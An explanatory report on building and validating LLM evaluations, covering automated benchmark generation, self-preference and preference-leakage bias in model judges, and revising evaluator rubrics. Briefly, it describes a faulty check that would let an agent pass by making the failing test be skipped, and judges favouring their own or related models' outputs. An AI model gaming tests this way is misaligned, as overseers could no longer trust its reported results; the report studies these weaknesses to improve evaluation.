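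BenchMeUp builds new cases for testing software engineering tools. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, wrote specifications for four tasks, including repairing bugs and reproducing reported problems. The specifications averaged 1,291 words. A model turned each one into search rules and a construction plan, and agents then searched GitHub for suitable code and built runnable cases from it. Each case took 36 minutes and $0.79 in model fees on average. The results look less complete as the checks become more demanding:

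| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| BenchMeUp could package the case | 196 of 198 |
| Existing tools could run on the packaged case | 189 of 196 |
| The case met all seven criteria, such as matching the specification and giving the expected outcome | 180 of 198 |
| On manual inspection, the case was a valid example of the task | 37 of 40 |
| On manual inspection, the command for checking solutions was faulty | 6 of 40 |

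The 189 usable cases therefore aren't necessarily valid. One faulty command accepted a change that made the software skip the failing test, so an agent could have passed without repairing anything. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend inspecting sample cases before using a benchmark, and say that researchers must still judge whether its correctness checks are adequate.

The $0.79 doesn't include the time people spent writing specifications and inspecting cases. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers build tests for robots and similar systems. It concludes that automation often moves costs into validation, auditing and maintenance instead of removing them. Few papers report comparable figures, so the review could compare costs only qualitatively, and the size of the shift is unknown.

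### What is known about how teams divide the work

The claim that teams usually make these choices separately rests on published guides and organisations' descriptions of their own practice, as no survey seems to have measured how often it happens. Anthropic's guide treats writing tasks, designing graders and maintaining the test set as separate steps. After trying several arrangements, the company found it most effective to have dedicated teams run the shared infrastructure while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. At Descript, which makes video editing software, the product team defines the criteria, language models apply them, and people periodically check the models' grades.

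*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) may be the closest thing to a survey. It draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models. They included designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing professionals, so people in many jobs deal with evaluation. But 19 interviews are too few to show how common any division of work is, and a common practice may not be the best one.

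### Different questions and different expertise

One argument for making the choices separately is that they need different kinds of answer. The share of customers who make dishonest claims is a fact the shop can estimate from its records. The number of cases needed for a given margin of error can be calculated. Whether an explanation matches the policy is a matter of interpretation, and how many wrongly refused customers the shop should accept is a value judgement.

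A fully automated tool can turn a judgement into a number without anyone noticing. For the bug repair task, Bouzenia and Pradel asked for "popular" projects, and a model set the minimum at 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The median project in the resulting benchmark had 141 stars, compared with 1,391 in Defects4J, an established benchmark for the same task. BenchMeUp saves its rules in a file, so a researcher who wants better-known projects can raise the minimum. This risk doesn't rule out letting a tool draft the choices, as long as someone reads the draft.

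The relevant knowledge is also split among different people. At the shop, the employee knows the policy, a fraud specialist knows the tricks, an engineer knows what the database records, and a finance manager knows what mistakes cost. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says experts are needed to prepare reference answers, define forbidden topics and interpret borderline results. It warns that a shortage of experts can delay the work, and suggests turning each review session into several reusable cases. RubricBench found that judges did much better with criteria written by people than with criteria they wrote themselves.

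Teams don't always keep these roles apart. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which teaching experts helped set the criteria for a chatbot. After working closely with the experts, the developers felt they had a reasonable sense of how the experts would apply the criteria and began to stand in for them. The shop could save its employee's time in the same way, but the employee and an engineer should first grade the same attempts separately to see whether they agree.

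### One model repeating its own mistake

Suppose a single model writes the shop's cases, prepares the answer key and judges the attempts. The policy allows refunds within thirty days of delivery, but the model counts from the order date. It writes a case in which a customer ordered a kettle 35 days ago and received it, cracked, 28 days ago, and it records a refusal as the correct decision. If the assistant makes the same mistake, it will refuse the refund and pass, and the results won't show the error.

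There is direct evidence that giving one model several roles can distort results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three then translated the texts into English. When each model judged the translations of the texts it had written, it ranked its own first on average.

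To measure this bias, the researchers took the rank a model received in its own test, where 1 is best, and subtracted its average rank in the other models' tests. A negative number means that the model did better in its own test:

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, with separate software scoring the translations | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
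| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

The models had some advantage on their own texts even when they didn't judge the translations, and a larger one when they did. Xu and colleagues think the advantage from writing the texts arises because models write repetitively in languages they are weaker in, and each model has its own patterns, which it then translates more easily. This advantage shrank when the researchers kept only the most varied texts. It was also much smaller when the models wrote in English, so this bias might have little effect on a refund test in English. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on tests they wrote.

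A related bias, *preference leakage*, occurs when a judge favours a model because that model was trained on data written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained smaller "student" models on the answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

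The researchers' leakage score measures how much more often a student wins with its related judge than its average across both judges. If each of two judges chose its own student in 62% of comparisons, the score would be 24%, because 62 is 24% more than 50. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data became more distant:

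| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same family | 2.8% |

The effect didn't appear everywhere. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the average scores were close to zero. Li and colleagues also found less leakage on mathematical questions than on subjective ones such as writing tasks, which is another reason to check refund amounts with code. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so the shop couldn't detect the problem by asking its judge whether an answer came from its student.

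In this experiment, models related to the judge wrote the training data, not the test cases. The results therefore show that a judge can favour habits it passed on through training data, but they do not show that a judge is more lenient when a related model writes the test. The large models also date from 2024. The finding matters most to the shop if its assistant was trained on data from a model related to the judge, which the supplier may not disclose.

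These results are stronger evidence against relying on a single model than against using a single tool. Bloom, for instance, lets researchers choose a different model for each stage. Using different models helps only if they don't share the misreading, so a person who knows the policy should still check at least a sample of the answer key.

### Finding out why a score moved

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, saw the pass rate on one of its tests fall from 97% to 11% in one day. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a supplier had upgraded the model that judged factual accuracy. The products hadn't become worse, but the team needed considerable time to confirm this. Finding the cause would have been harder if the team had also replaced the test cases that day.

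Changing one part at a time makes such causes easier to find, but it can miss effects that appear only when two parts change together. Suppose the shop introduces new cases and a new judge, and tries every combination:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old cases** | 88% | 84% |
| **New cases** | 86% | 78% |

The new judge alone lowers the pass rate by 4 points and the new cases alone by 2. Together they lower it by 10, because the new judge is especially strict on the new cases. A team that tested each change only separately would have expected a pass rate of 82% from the two combined. If the team has saved its transcripts, it can fill in the whole table without running the assistant again on the old cases.

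Automation can make these comparisons easier. Bloom keeps its settings in one file and can reuse the same scenarios with a different model playing the user. But it normally writes new scenarios when researchers rerun it, so a change in the result may come partly from the new scenarios. To explain a change in a score, a team needs to be able to hold each part of the evaluation fixed, whether people or software chose it.

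### Who sets the threshold

A product manager who wants to launch the assistant has a reason to prefer a low threshold. Automated tools add a second temptation by making it easy to generate another test set. If the assistant's true pass rate is 83%, it has about a 26% chance of reaching 85% on one set of 200 independent cases. If the manager generates five such sets and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 78% (1 − 0.74⁵).

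Someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should therefore set the threshold and the number of test runs in advance, and the shop should report every run. This is a strong reason to keep the people who want a pass out of the final decision, but it isn't a reason to choose the cases, rubric and judge separately, since an independent team could choose all three together.

### The case for revising the parts together

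Making these choices strictly separately can also do harm. A rubric that works with one judge may fail with another, and people may not know what they want until they have graded some results (criteria drift). In the chatbot project, the teaching experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them, and found disagreements with the model judge when they compared its scores with the chatbot's answers. If the rubric had been final before anyone chose a judge, they would have discovered these problems too late to change it.

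MagicSchool's evaluation programme shows what joint revision can achieve. The company used 21 automated evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure, such as a mathematical error or excessive praise, and analysts investigated the flagged results. Over six months, the evaluators flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags.

Rohlfs and colleagues revised three parts of each evaluator together:

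- **The panel.** The same judge could score a result up to five times, and the result failed only if every run failed it.
- **The judge model.** The team chose among Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5. The best model often depended on the size of the panel, so the team chose the two as a pair.
- **The rubric.** Many evaluators now had to find a clear failure that dominated the response. For example, three phrases of praise close together had once been enough for a fail. Under the new rule, there had to be at least five, and the praise had to crowd out the educational content.

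The team compared versions on two fixed datasets. It used 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases to measure how often the evaluators flagged a case, and 570 obvious failures to check whether the more lenient rubrics still caught serious problems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
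| Median share of cases that an evaluator flagged | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Obvious failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but they probably overstate how well the evaluators would do on new cases. The team chose the final versions using the same cases it reported results on. It also used partly different methods to check the flags before and after the revision. The obvious failures were ones that both people and several models had agreed on, so catching all of them is only weak evidence of how well the evaluators catch subtler problems. Some evaluators had very few such cases, and with only 12, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Five other evaluators, which checked whether responses followed instructions, still raised too many alarms and weren't ready for use.

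The team changed several parts at once, so it can't say exactly how much each one contributed. In an early trial with fixed rubrics, running the judge three times instead of once reduced flags by about 40% for three evaluators. If the runs had made independent errors, almost all the false flags should have disappeared, so the judge was mostly repeating the same mistakes. The team's records suggest that the rubrics made the biggest difference.

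The solution also depends on what the evaluators are for. MagicSchool's rule, which fails a result only if every run fails it, makes sense when false alarms waste analysts' time, but it would be dangerous for the shop's release decision. The shop's judge passes 40% of bad results in a single run. With three independent runs under this rule, it would pass 78% of them (1 − 0.6³). If the judge repeated its errors across runs, the figure would be lower, but not below 40%.

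MagicSchool's experience is therefore good evidence for revising the parts together, but weak evidence for handing them all to one automated tool, because people made the choices and read individual examples. A data scientist and former teacher led the work, and another data scientist and two engineers reviewed the evaluators. The team also kept both datasets fixed while it changed everything else.

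Splitting the work may help automated tools too. Bouzenia and Pradel gave their four specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and asked it to build the benchmarks directly. Only 10 of its 200 cases met all the criteria. BenchMeUp, which works in separate stages and reruns each case in a clean environment, managed 180 of 198. The reruns exposed at least one problem in 108 of BenchMeUp's cases, which its agents then fixed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BenchMeUp used a stronger model for planning and searching, while Codex used only the cheaper model that built BenchMeUp's cases. Codex also cost just $0.07 per case.

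The shop can combine the two approaches by making the choices together at first and separating them later. During tuning, the employee, the fraud specialist and an engineer can revise the cases, rubric and judge together, and a tool such as Bloom can draft scenarios. Before the final test, someone outside this group should check a sample of the answer key and the judge's verdicts, and the finance manager should set the overall threshold.
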